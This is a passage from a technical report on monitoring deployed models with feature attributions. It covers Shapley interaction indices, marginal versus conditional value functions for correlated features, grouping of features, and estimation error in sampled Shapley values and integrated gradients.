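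*iPDP* (2023) tracks a feature's effect directly using partial dependence, the average prediction when a feature is set to each of several values in turn. In an artificial data stream, a feature's effect on the correct answer reversed from positive to negative, and a decision tree that kept learning from the stream adapted to the change. The partial dependence curve showed the reversal, while the feature's importance scores could show only that something had changed. Those scores came from shuffling the feature's values, and signed attributions might have done better. The experiment also depends on a model that keeps learning, because the effects in a fixed model don't reverse when the world changes.

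Some researchers give up completeness instead. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the impossibility theorems as a main reason for designing an attribution method whose scores do not have to sum to the prediction. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness overly restrictive and keeps only linearity. *Feature Importance* also questions why importance should add up when features interact, although it is about how much features improve a model, not about single predictions. If a monitor used attributions without completeness, changes in them would no longer have to account for a change in the average prediction, and a prediction could change without any attribution changing.

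### Interaction indices

It is also possible to keep completeness and add separate numbers for interactions. Most such methods start from the discrete derivative of two features i and j, given a set T of other features that are already present:

Δᵢⱼv(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

This is the effect of adding both features minus the effects of adding each one alone. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) explains that a positive value means the features reinforce each other, and a negative value means they are partly redundant. The Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over all sets T, with weights similar to those in the Shapley value.

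With only two features, computing the interaction requires no averaging. For f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, the interaction is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1 at (1, 1) and 3 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 9 at (−3, −3). A monitor tracking the interaction would detect this change, which the ordinary attributions do not show.

With more than two features, there is more than one way to define an index. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, explain that linearity, symmetry, dummy and completeness determine a unique method for single features, but not once interactions receive their own numbers. The product of three features illustrates the disagreement. At (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, the output is 1. If the method may report only single features and pairs, the main indices give these values:

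| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

The Shapley interaction index is not complete, because its values for single features are the ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to the full output before the values for pairs are added. The Shapley–Taylor index is complete, but it assigns all interactions of three or more features to the largest groups it may report, here pairs. Tsai and colleagues criticise it for favouring the largest groups too heavily.

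Their own index, Faith-Shap, uses the sum of single-feature and pair terms that best fits the model's output across all sets of features. It is the only index of this kind that satisfies all four axioms, but it gives each feature −1/6 here, although no feature ever lowers the output. An operator who needs the numbers to add up to the prediction can use either of the complete indices, but thresholds set for one will not suit the other. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) calls the choice of a unique definition an open question.

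The sign of an interaction can also be ambiguous. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that a negative value could mean that two features substitute for each other or that one switches the other off. At (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, the maximum of x₁ and x₂ has an interaction of −1 because either feature is enough. The model x₁(1 − x₂) also has an interaction of −1, but because x₂ blocks x₁. With two features, an operator can distinguish these cases by the features' separate effects, which are 1 and 1 for the maximum and 1 and 0 for the other model. With many features, an index averages over many sets of features, which can hide the distinction.

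Interaction indices also don't correct for a summary that discards signs. In the first example, where the features are +1 or −1, the interaction is +1 or −1 when the features are independent and always +1 when they are identical, so its mean absolute value is 1 in both windows. An operator who tracked the signed means of the ordinary attributions would already have found the change.

The biggest practical problem with monitoring interactions is their number. A model with 50 features has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. If a monitor checks each feature every hour, with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand per check, it will produce about one false alarm a day. If it also checks every pair, it will produce about 30 a day.

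The indices can also require a lot of computation. According to *TT-FSI* (2026), the exact formula for Faith-Shap requires the value of every possible set of features, which for 50 features means more than a thousand trillion model outputs. Fumagalli and colleagues instead estimate interactions from a sample of sets. Their method also estimates the variance of the results, which an operator could use to set thresholds. Exact computation is easier for tree ensembles, and *How do features act in an individual prediction?* lists methods that do it.

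Interactions are harder to measure in language models because every word or passage can be a feature and every run is slow. Butler, Agarwal and Kang (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, report that an earlier method, SPEX, needs tens of thousands of model runs. Their method needs fewer because it assumes that a large interaction usually comes with smaller ones among the same features. It hides parts of the input, records the model's outputs, fits a tree-based model to them and extracts the interactions from the fitted model. The features it selected influenced the output over 20 per cent more than those selected by methods that ignore interactions. This suggests that interactions are worth measuring in language models, but the paper tested explanations for individual inputs and did not test alarms.

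Tracking one number for all interactions together takes less compute. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) describes the Shapley residual, which measures how far a model departs from a simple sum of effects. A simpler version takes the total change in output from the baseline and subtracts the effect of adding each feature alone. For 50 features, this needs 52 model runs per input. For f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, the result rises from 1 to 9 when the inputs move from (1, 1) to (−3, −3). But the result is also a sum, so interactions can cancel. For x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, it stays at 0 when the two products change from 1 and −1 to −1 and 1.

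## What happens when features are correlated?

Features can be correlated in the data even when a model has no interactions between them. For example, people with higher incomes tend to pay higher rents, regardless of how a model uses the two figures. When features are correlated, a Shapley method must either use the present features to estimate the absent ones or ignore the correlation. These two choices can give different attributions for the same prediction, and monitors built on them fail in different ways.

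### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

For an input x and a set S of present features, the two value functions are:

- marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]
- conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

E stands for an average over the data. The marginal version keeps the present features at their actual values and draws the absent ones from the whole background set, regardless of the present values. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) points out that this preserves the correlations among the absent features and breaks only their connection with the present ones. The conditional version averages the model's output over inputs that share the present values, so it also preserves that connection.

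Suppose a lender's model returns an applicant's income, x₁, as its score and ignores their rent, x₂. The lender has rescaled both features to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.8, so applicants with a rent of 1 have an average income of 0.8. For an applicant at (1, 1), the two value functions give:

| Features present | Marginal | Conditional |
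|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

In the marginal version, adding x₂ never changes the value, so the attributions are (1, 0). In the conditional version, x₂ contributes 0.8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages 0.4. Income (x₁) contributes 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, which averages 0.6, so the attributions are (0.6, 0.4).

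The names and the software can both mislead an operator. Many papers call marginal attributions "interventional" or "off-manifold" and conditional ones "observational" or "on-manifold", where the manifold is the region that realistic data occupy. Janzing and colleagues note that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages in 2017, but approximated them with marginal averages because these are easier to compute. An operator who runs KernelSHAP therefore normally gets marginal attributions. Specialists also confuse the two approaches. For example, Mougan and colleagues cite two papers that favour conditional attributions as sources for the marginal approach.

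Integrated gradients does not use correlations between features. For a linear model, it gives each feature its coefficient times its distance from the baseline, which equals the marginal attribution if the baseline is the average input. In the lender's example, it also gives (1, 0).

### Alarms over a feature the model ignores

For any applicant in the example, the conditional attributions are x₁ − 0.4x₂ for income and 0.4x₂ for rent. If rents rise by one standard deviation while incomes stay the same, the average attribution falls by 0.4 for income and rises by 0.4 for rent. The predictions do not change, but a monitor could raise alerts for both features, including income, which has not changed.

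Higher rents might still make loans harder to repay, which would make the model less accurate. But the conditional attribution of rent measures only the information rent provides about income, so a change in it would not show whether repayment had become harder. Checking the raw rents would detect the same rise with less computation.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, used health records from 25,535 people to study a linear model that predicted death within five years from four features. The model did not use body mass index. When they included body mass index among the features to be explained, it received conditional attributions, and the importance of the other features fell.

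Adding a column to the explanation can change conditional attributions even if the model stays the same. In the lender's example, income's attribution at (1, 1) is 1 when income is the only feature explained and 0.6 once the operator adds rent. An operator who adds a column the model doesn't use between two monitoring windows would see drift in the attributions of the existing columns.

Crediting features that a model doesn't use can be useful in an audit. Chen and colleagues mention a model that excludes a sensitive feature but depends on it indirectly through other features. Conditional attributions can reveal this dependence, although Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find features that stand in for the sensitive one.

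### A change in correlation that a linear model hides

Taly and Sato warn that attribution monitoring can miss a change in how features vary together if the model has no interactions. In a linear model, each attribution depends only on its own feature, so its drift is proportional to that feature's drift. But Mougan and colleagues give an example in which Shapley values do detect a new correlation in the inputs to a linear model. The two claims differ because they concern different value functions.

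Suppose a lender scores applicants with f = x₁ + x₂, where each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The features are independent in the reference window but have a correlation of 0.8 in the live window, so the variance of the scores rises from 2 to 3.6. If the lender approves everyone who scores above 3, the approval rate rises from 1.7% to 5.7%.

The marginal attributions are x₁ and x₂. Neither feature's own distribution has changed, so each attribution still has a variance of 1. A monitor that checks them one at a time therefore detects no change. Taly and Sato describe this case.

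With a correlation of ρ, the conditional attribution of x₁ is

φ₁ = x₁ + (ρ/2)(x₁ − x₂).

The second term appears because each feature now carries information about the other. If the operator re-estimates ρ from the live data, the variance of each attribution rises from 1 to about 1.22. If the software keeps the reference value of ρ = 0, the second term disappears and the conditional attributions are also x₁ and x₂. Mougan and colleagues' example therefore works only because they recalculate the averages on the new data. Their formula for the value of x₁ alone contains an algebraic error, but their conclusion that the attributions change is correct.

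The re-estimated signal is weak and does not grow steadily with the correlation:

| Correlation | Variance of predictions | Variance of each marginal attribution | Variance of each conditional attribution, re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1.31 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 1 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Each conditional attribution has the same distribution when the features are identical as when they are independent, so a monitor that checks features separately misses the largest change. At a correlation of 0.8, the mean absolute attribution is about 11 per cent higher than under independence, while the standard deviation of the predictions is 34 per cent higher, so a simple check on predictions would be more sensitive.

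Re-estimation also brings back alarms over unused features. The next table compares three changes under each set-up. In the first two, no prediction changes:

| Change | Marginal attributions | Conditional, reference estimates kept | Conditional, re-estimated on live data |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₁; average of x₂ rises by 1 | no change | averages move by −0.4 and +0.4 | no change |
| f = x₁; correlation falls from 0.8 to 0 | no change | variance for x₁ rises from 0.52 to 1.16 | variances go from 0.52 to 1 and from 0.16 to 0 |
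| f = x₁ + x₂; correlation rises from 0 to 0.8 | no change | no change | both variances rise from 1 to 1.22 |

Mougan and colleagues present two advantages of attribution monitoring: it detects a new correlation even with a linear model, and it is unaffected by features the model does not use. The table shows that these single-feature checks cannot provide both. Only re-estimated conditional attributions detect the third change, and they also react to the second. Their example of an unused feature avoids the conflict because that feature is independent of the others.

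Their experiments with changing correlations do not test the linear case, because the models multiply two features. In one experiment the correct answer was x₁x₂ + x₃, and they increased the correlation between x₁ and x₂ in steps. They measured how closely each drift score followed that increase, with 1 meaning a perfect straight-line relation. Their attribution detector scored 0.99, barely ahead of the 0.97 for a distance between the distributions of predictions. A classifier trained on raw inputs scored 0.18, but if it was a logistic regression, like the attribution detector, it was unlikely to detect the change, because the features' averages stayed the same. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a more flexible check on inputs would perform.

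Mougan and colleagues also compared marginal and conditional attributions. They trained linear models on 2014 census data from California and used a linear detector to distinguish those data from 2018 data from Puerto Rico. For predicting income, the detector's AUC was 0.736438 with marginal attributions and 0.736439 with conditional ones, and the results for three other tasks were just as close.

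The choice may still matter despite this agreement. Chen and colleagues show that if the features are normally distributed, a linear model's conditional attributions are also weighted sums of the features. A linear detector can usually undo that mixing, so it would reach almost the same AUC even if the two sets of attributions were very different. The detector's coefficients were also nearly identical, which suggests that the attributions hardly differed in this test. A fairer comparison would use strongly correlated features and monitor each feature separately, as the commercial tools do.

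### Redundant features and retraining

If two features are always equal in the training data, training cannot determine which one the model should use. The models f = x₁, f = x₂ and f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 all make the same predictions on such data. Suppose both features have an average of 0, and the feed that supplies x₁ later fails and records 0 for everyone:

| Model | Marginal attributions at (1, 1) | Conditional attributions at (1, 1) | Output for the same person after x₁ fails |
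|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| x₂ | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) states that any two models that give the same outputs on realistic data have the same conditional attributions, because computing these attributions involves running the models only on realistic data. Their marginal attributions can still differ.

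An operator who compares attributions before and after retraining can therefore get an alarm even if the predictions haven't changed. If retraining replaces x₁ with x₂, the marginal attributions switch from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Amazon's ranking score, with the old model as its reference, would fall to 0.63 and trigger an alert. Conditional attributions would stay at (0.5, 0.5). With marginal attributions, the operator can avoid the false alarm by recomputing the reference window's attributions with the new model.

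The switch is still worth recording because it changes which data source the model relies on. Only the marginal attributions show that the first model would fail completely without x₁ and that the second would not be affected. This difference matters if one feed is less reliable than the other. At Google, the model relied on F4 and F6 in place of F1 after retraining, probably because they carried some of the same information. Before the migration, the features' predictive value alone would not have shown that the model depended on the F1 feed.

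Conditional attributions can even miss the failure when it happens. This occurs with the model f = x₁ when both features follow the same bell curve and the conditional averages are kept from the reference window. Before the failure, x₁ equals x₂, so both attributions are x₂/2. Afterwards, the expected output given x₂ alone is still x₂, but the actual output is 0, so the attribution of x₂ stays at x₂/2 and that of x₁ becomes −x₂/2. Because the bell curve is symmetric around 0, each attribution has exactly the same distribution as before. The signed mean, the mean absolute value and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance would all show no change in either feature's attributions, although every prediction had become 0. With marginal attributions, the mean absolute value for x₁ would drop to zero.

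Engineers can reduce the problem through how they train the model. Chen and colleagues compared two kinds of linear regression that discourage large coefficients. Lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values and tends to choose a few features from a correlated group. Elastic Net adds a penalty on their squares and tends to spread weight across the group. For two identical features, coefficients of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both have an absolute sum of 1, but their squares sum to 1 and 0.5, so the squared penalty favours an even split. The marginal attributions are then less likely to jump from one feature to the other after retraining, and the model loses less if one feed fails. However, a fault in either feed can now affect its predictions.

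### Inputs that could not exist

To compute a marginal attribution, the software runs the model on combinations of values from different inputs. For example, it may replace a 25-year-old applicant's three-year credit history with a 35-year history from the background set. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where a person whose marital status is "never married" can be assigned the relationship "husband".

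This can happen often even when the correlation is imperfect. In the first example, with a correlation of 0.8, income and rent differ by more than 1.26 standard deviations for about 5 per cent of real applicants. When the software takes the two values from separate applicants, that share rises to about 37 per cent.

Marginal Shapley attributions use artificial inputs that break the correlations between features. Training hardly constrained the model's outputs for such inputs, as with a baseline far from the data. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) makes this objection to related methods that measure a feature's importance by shuffling its values among the inputs. These methods combine the results differently from Shapley methods, but shuffling produces the same kind of artificial input. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*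 (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeats the objection and proposes alternatives that take account of the other features or limit how much a feature's value can change.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) illustrates the consequences with an image classifier that labels pictures with many random black pixels as "dog". If the attribution software fills in absent pixels with black, the attributions for a real picture of a dog may depend heavily on this quirk. Retraining the classifier could remove the quirk and set off a monitor's alarm, even if the labels for all ordinary pictures stayed the same.

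Frye and colleagues measured how often such artificial inputs lead to wrong explanations. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99 per cent of the points, all the features were close to the same value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1 per cent, the outliers, the first five features were close to the opposite value from the rest. An isolation forest model identified every outlier. They counted an explanation as correct if those first five features received the five largest attributions.

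Marginal attributions failed this test for about a quarter of outliers when the features had very little noise, and for about two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional attributions made far fewer errors. Marginal attributions failed because they mix values from different points, which creates new outliers. Even when the first five features were absent, the model often received features near 0 alongside features near 1 and scored the combination as abnormal. But Frye and colleagues generated the data themselves, so they could draw the conditional values from the exact distribution. An operator has to estimate that distribution, and errors in the estimate would reduce the advantage of conditional attributions.

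Broken data feeds also produce impossible combinations. If the marital-status feed fails and records "never married" for everyone, the model will receive records of husbands who have never married. Its behaviour on such records then affects real predictions. Marginal attributions are partly based on that behaviour, so some impossible inputs are relevant to a monitor meant to catch pipeline faults. However, most of the combinations the software creates do not correspond to any likely fault, and they still affect the average.

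Because models that agree on real data can have different marginal attributions, someone can also deliberately make a model's attributions look harmless.

### The dispute over the right value function

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal attributions on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's true features from the values that enter the program. True features such as income and rent may influence each other or share a cause, but the input values are the only causes of the program's output, and someone can change one without changing the others. Setting some inputs by hand and averaging the output over the natural values of the rest gives exactly the marginal value function. They argue that a feature the program ignores should get zero attribution, and that approximating the conditional average more closely makes SHAP worse.

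That argument fits well when a data fault in a pipeline changes the recorded income, because the program's input changes but the applicant's rent does not, as in Janzing and colleagues' hypothetical intervention. It fits less well when incomes rise across a region, because rents are likely to rise too.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) take the opposite view in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They extend KernelSHAP to correlated features and warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even for a simple linear model. Janzing and colleagues cite this work as an example of an improvement they consider flawed.

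Experiments have not settled whether marginal or conditional attributions are correct, because each side measures error against its own definition. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and defined the correct attribution as a feature's coefficient times its distance from its average. Marginal attributions were closer to this value on both artificial data and smartphone motion data. But for a linear model, this value is the marginal attribution, so the result shows only how much conditional attributions differ from marginal ones. Aas and colleagues treat the conditional values as the true ones and report that their method approximates them more accurately.

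Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional attributions depends on the purpose. Marginal attributions are "true to the model", and conditional ones are "true to the data". In the first of two applications, they trained a logistic regression to predict default using data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they then reset up to ten features to their average values, in order of attribution. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when the order came from marginal attributions. This result is nearly guaranteed, because a feature's marginal attribution for the log-odds is exactly the amount by which they fall when that feature is reset to its average.

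In the second application, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a Lasso model and ranked the genes by their average absolute attributions. Conditional attributions found more of the 40 genes than marginal attributions did, because Lasso leaves out some useful genes correlated with the ones it selects. An Elastic Net model with marginal attributions did about as well. It took seconds to tune and train, whereas estimating the quantities needed for the conditional attributions took six hours on a 2018 laptop.

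Frye and colleagues provide further evidence that conditional attributions describe the data. They trained a model to predict whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features, each recording use of another drug. They also trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible sets of these features and divided the gain in accuracy among the features. The resulting shares agreed with the original model's conditional attributions, once they had averaged those attributions using the correct answers. This helps a researcher who wants to know which features are predictive, but an operator wants to know what a particular deployed model will do, and the retrained models are not deployed.

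A third option uses causal knowledge. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) replaces the conditional average with the average that would result if someone set the present features to their observed values in the real world. In the lender's example, if income affects rent but not the reverse, setting the rent leaves income unchanged, and the attributions are (1, 0). If rent determined income, they would be (0.6, 0.4). If a hidden common cause explains the whole correlation, the causal values equal the marginal ones. The method requires operators to know which case applies to every pair of features, and few do.

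Researchers are still comparing the options, for example in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024), and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice a source of controversy. For monitoring a fixed model, marginal attributions are the better default. They ignore columns the model does not use, show which data feeds it depends on and need no model of how the features vary together. Their main weaknesses are that they can evaluate the model on impossible inputs and miss changes in correlation, so an operator should combine them with checks on predictions and important correlations. Conditional attributions suit an audit for hidden dependence better than an hourly alarm, especially if the software must re-estimate the relations between features for every window.

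### Grouping correlated features

A simpler remedy is to monitor correlated features together. Taly and Sato suggest this for a house-price model whose city and school district features both describe location. Aas and colleagues also propose combining the attributions of dependent features.

Grouping solves several of the problems above. The three models built from identical features have different marginal attributions, but in each model the attributions sum to 1 at (1, 1), so retraining does not cause an alarm. When the feed for x₁ fails under the model f = x₁, the conditional attributions of −x₂/2 and x₂/2 sum to 0 for every input. The mean absolute value of the sum therefore drops to zero, which makes it possible to detect a failure that was not visible in the separate attributions.

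Summing the attributions of a group of features can also reveal a new correlation in a linear model. For f = x₁ + x₂, the group's attribution is x₁ + x₂, and its variance rises from 2 to 3.6 as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.8. This sum is the whole prediction here, but in a model with 40 features it would isolate the part that comes from those two. A check on the total prediction could miss the change in that part.

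The software can either add up the separate attributions of a group of correlated features or treat the group as a single player in the Shapley calculation, as in *groupShapley* (2021). The two methods can disagree when groups interact in the model. For the model x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, each feature has an attribution of 1/3, so the attributions of x₁ and x₂ add up to 2/3. If x₁ and x₂ form one player and x₃ is the other, the group's attribution is 1/2.

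Treating the group as one player also makes its members enter or leave together, so the software never combines one applicant's income with another's rent. If the group is independent of all the other features, its marginal and conditional attributions are the same, because no correlation remains that would make them differ.

Real features rarely fall into such separate groups. Suppose each feature in a series has a correlation of 0.8 with the next, and the correlation falls to 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41 for features two, three and four steps apart. A rule that joins any two features with a correlation above 0.6 will put the whole series in one group, even though its ends may be almost unrelated. Lowering the threshold enlarges the groups until one contains every feature, and its attribution is then just the prediction minus the reference output. Raising the threshold leaves correlated features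 in different groups, so the choice between marginal and conditional attributions matters again.

Grouping also hides shifts within a group. If the model stops using x₁ and starts using x₂, the group's sum does not show that the model now depends on a different feed. An operator can base the alarm on the group's sum and keep the separate marginal attributions for finding the source of a fault.

Chen and colleagues suggest a more ambitious approach, expressing the inputs as independent factors. For income and rent, the factors could be the sum and the difference, which are independent if the two features follow a joint bell curve with equal variances. The lender's model f = x₁ is half the sum plus half the difference. At (1, 1), the sum gets an attribution of 1 and the difference gets 0 with either value function, and every combination of a realistic sum and a realistic difference is a plausible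 applicant. But a fault in the income feed would change both factors, so an engineer would have to translate the alarm back into the original features. Factors and groups chosen from the training data can also stop being independent after deployment. If rents become more variable than incomes, the sum and the difference become correlated, and the operator has to choose a value function after all.

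## How much of a change in attributions is estimation noise?

Once an operator has fixed the model, the reference and the value function, every attribution has one correct value. Software usually only estimates this value, and the estimate can vary between runs on the same input. Each window is also a sample of the inputs the model could have received. Attributions will therefore differ slightly between windows even when nothing has changed, and an alarm threshold has to allow for that.

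### Sampling the orders

Computing an exact Shapley value for a model with 40 features requires outputs for 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) feature sets, and a background set of 100 inputs multiplies the number of model runs by 100. Unless the model is built from decision trees, the software usually has to estimate the value by sampling.

The simplest method averages each feature's contributions over a random sample of orders instead of over every order. According to *Confounder Analysis in Measuring Representation in Product Funnels* (2022), the exact calculation grows with 2ⁿ for n features, while m sampled orders need about m × n model outputs. With 40 features and 100 orders, that is about 4,000 outputs.

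In the earlier example of f = x₁ + x₁x₂ at (2, 3), x₁ contributes 2 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second. The Shapley value is 5, and every sampled contribution differs from it by 3, so the standard deviation is 3. Averaging over 100 random orders divides this by √100, so the standard error is 0.3. About 95 per cent of runs would give x₁ an attribution between 4.4 and 5.6. Cutting the standard error to 0.03 would take 10,000 orders.

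The same formula gives the number of orders needed for a chosen precision. To be within 0.5 of the correct value with 95 per cent probability, the software needs (1.96 × 3 / 0.5)², or about 139 orders. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) also covers the case in which the operator knows only the range of the contributions. With a range of 6, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, gives 266 orders. The software must use the largest number of orders that any feature needs.

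*Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) describes how to reduce the error by choosing orders that are spread more evenly than random draws. In the two-feature example, pairing an order with its reverse gives exactly 5 from two orders, although some error usually remains when three or more features interact. For KernelSHAP, *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) provides confidence intervals and a way to detect when the software has drawn enough samples.

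### Errors that average out and errors that stay

If the software draws new orders for each input, the errors are independent, so a standard error of 0.3 per input shrinks to 0.003 for the average over a window of 10,000 inputs. An operator who tracks signed means can therefore use very rough attributions, as long as there are many of them. Suppose the true attributions vary between inputs with a standard deviation of 1, and computing time allows 10,000 orders. One order on each of 10,000 inputs gives the average a standard error of about 0.03, while 100 orders on each of 100 inputs gives 0.10.

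The mean absolute value does not benefit in the same way, because random errors in both directions count as positive and no longer cancel. Suppose that, on every input, a feature contributes +3 in half of the possible feature orders and −3 in the other half, so its correct attribution is 0. With 100 sampled orders per input, the estimates scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and their mean absolute value is about 0.24 however many inputs the window contains. Cutting the number of orders to 25 to save time doubles this to about 0.48, which a monitor would report as a doubling of the feature's importance.

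Adding more inputs to the window also does not reduce error from the background set. For the model f = x, each attribution is the input minus the background mean. If the feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the software draws 100 background inputs, the background mean will typically be off by 0.1, which shifts every attribution in the window by that same amount.

When both windows use the same background sample, this error cancels from the change in the signed mean. If the software draws a new sample for each window, the difference between the two means has a standard deviation of about 0.14, even with 10,000 inputs per window and no drift. The difference would then exceed an alert threshold of 0.05 by chance in about 72 per cent of comparisons.

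This shared error probably explains why the intensive-care rankings of Yuan and colleagues changed with the background set, even though each ranking summed absolute attributions over thousands of patients. Most of the changes in rank were small. When they divided each ranking into quarters, the features in a given quarter overlapped by an average of 0.87 out of 1 between redraws of the background set, even with only 100 background inputs.

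### Integration error

Integrated gradients does not sample random orders, but the software replaces the integral with a sum over steps. For f = x², with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, the slope rises steadily from 0 to 2 and the correct attribution is 1. With ten steps, using the slope at the left-hand end of each step gives 0.1 × (0 + 0.2 + … + 1.8) = 0.9. The right-hand ends give 1.1, and the midpoints give exactly 1.

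*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (Swain and Singhi, 2024) gives an approximate upper bound on the left-hand error. The bound is the sum, over all steps, of the rate at which the slope changes times half the square of the step's width. Here that is 10 × 2 × 0.005 = 0.1, which equals the actual error.

Unlike sampling error, this error is the same every time the software runs with the same settings. With ten left-hand steps, every attribution for f = x² is 10 per cent too low, so a rise from 1 to 4 appears as a rise from 0.9 to 3.6, which the monitor would still detect. But if an engineer increased the number of steps from 10 to 100 between two windows, every attribution would rise by 10 per cent even if the data stayed the same.

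The number of steps needed varies widely. Swain and Singhi computed attributions for an image classifier, InceptionV3, on about 40,000 photographs and compared their sum with the change in output:

| Steps | Average error in the total |
|---|---|
| 16 | 71% |
| 32 | 37% |
| 64 | 17% |
| 128 | 7% |

Even 128 steps did not bring the error within the 5 per cent limit that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. Placing the steps where the slope changes fastest cut the error at 16 steps from 71 to 40 per cent, but made almost no difference at 128. By contrast, *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports errors below 1 per cent with as few as 8 steps in a test on 1,012 images. An operator therefore has to measure the error on the model being monitored. Some language-model calculations use far more steps. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points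 for each of 123 reference inputs and 2,048 for each of five others, a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations.

### What the completeness check can miss

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output equals the integration error in the total. This gap does not measure the error in each feature's attribution, because positive and negative errors can cancel. For f = x₁² − x₂² + x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, the correct attributions are 1, −1 and 1. A left Riemann sum with ten steps gives 0.9, −0.9 and 1, which add up to the correct total of 1 even though the first two are each wrong by 10 per cent.

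*Revealing Pathway Interactions* shows the same pattern on a larger scale, attributing the output to paths through a network instead of to input features. The total was already accurate at 8 steps, but the ranking of the paths took longer to settle. For the vast majority of images, the leading paths at 64 steps overlapped by more than 0.9 with those at 512 steps.

Passing the check is even weaker evidence of accuracy for sampled Shapley values. In the two-feature example, either order alone gives attributions that add up to 8, but neither gives the correct 5 and 3. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found that the totals of 3,240 KernelSHAP explanations were correct to within 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, but notes that KernelSHAP forces its estimates to add up, so this result does not measure stability.

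### Noisy gradients along the path

Using more steps does not remove every source of noise in integrated gradients. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) studied attributions that highlight irrelevant background pixels. They found that, on the straight path from a black image to a photograph, the slopes for individual pixels could be large even where the output had almost stopped changing. These slopes nearly cancelled across pixels, but similar slopes recurred along the path, so individual pixels accumulated large attributions.

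Suppose f = x₁ + 100(x₂ − x₃), where x₂ and x₃ are neighbouring pixels that always have the same brightness, so the output depends only on x₁. At (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, the attributions are 1, 100 and −100. If both neighbouring pixels darken from 1 to 0.9, their attributions become 90 and −90 while the output stays the same. These attributions are exact, so the change is not estimation noise and rerunning the software would not reveal the problem.

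Guided integrated gradients is designed to avoid such regions. At each step it moves only the pixels with the smallest slopes, for example the lowest 10 per cent, until every pixel reaches its value in the photograph. Kapishnikov and colleagues report less noise outside the object in the image. The method satisfies completeness in theory, but Swain and Singhi found that its totals were off by 61 per cent at 128 steps. It is also slower for a single input because it must compute its steps in sequence. *IDGI* (2023) traced noise to each step of the sum and distinguished it from numerical error, so a more accurate integral would not remove it.

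### How much attributions vary from run to run

Patel trained a random forest on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then ran KernelSHAP and LIME several times on the predictions for the same 120 people. Between two runs of KernelSHAP, the attribution for age typically changed by 0.0003, in units of probability. LIME's coefficients have different units, so Patel compared each method's changes as a share of its total attributions. By that measure, LIME varied five times as much as KernelSHAP. The correlation between the feature rankings from two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME.

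Other changes in attributions can be compared with these figures. Patel rounded each person's age to the middle of a band, in six different ways, without retraining the model. The change in KernelSHAP's attribution for age was 2.4 to 59 times its run-to-run variation across the six cases. The change in LIME's attribution exceeded its run-to-run variation in only two cases. In the other four, someone comparing two single runs of LIME could not have distinguished the effect of rounding from noise.

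TreeSHAP has no sampling error of this kind. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) ran it ten times on the same input and found zero variance. The variance for KernelSHAP was 0.007, compared with 0.145 between different models. A monitor that uses TreeSHAP still has to allow for the random choice of inputs in each window.

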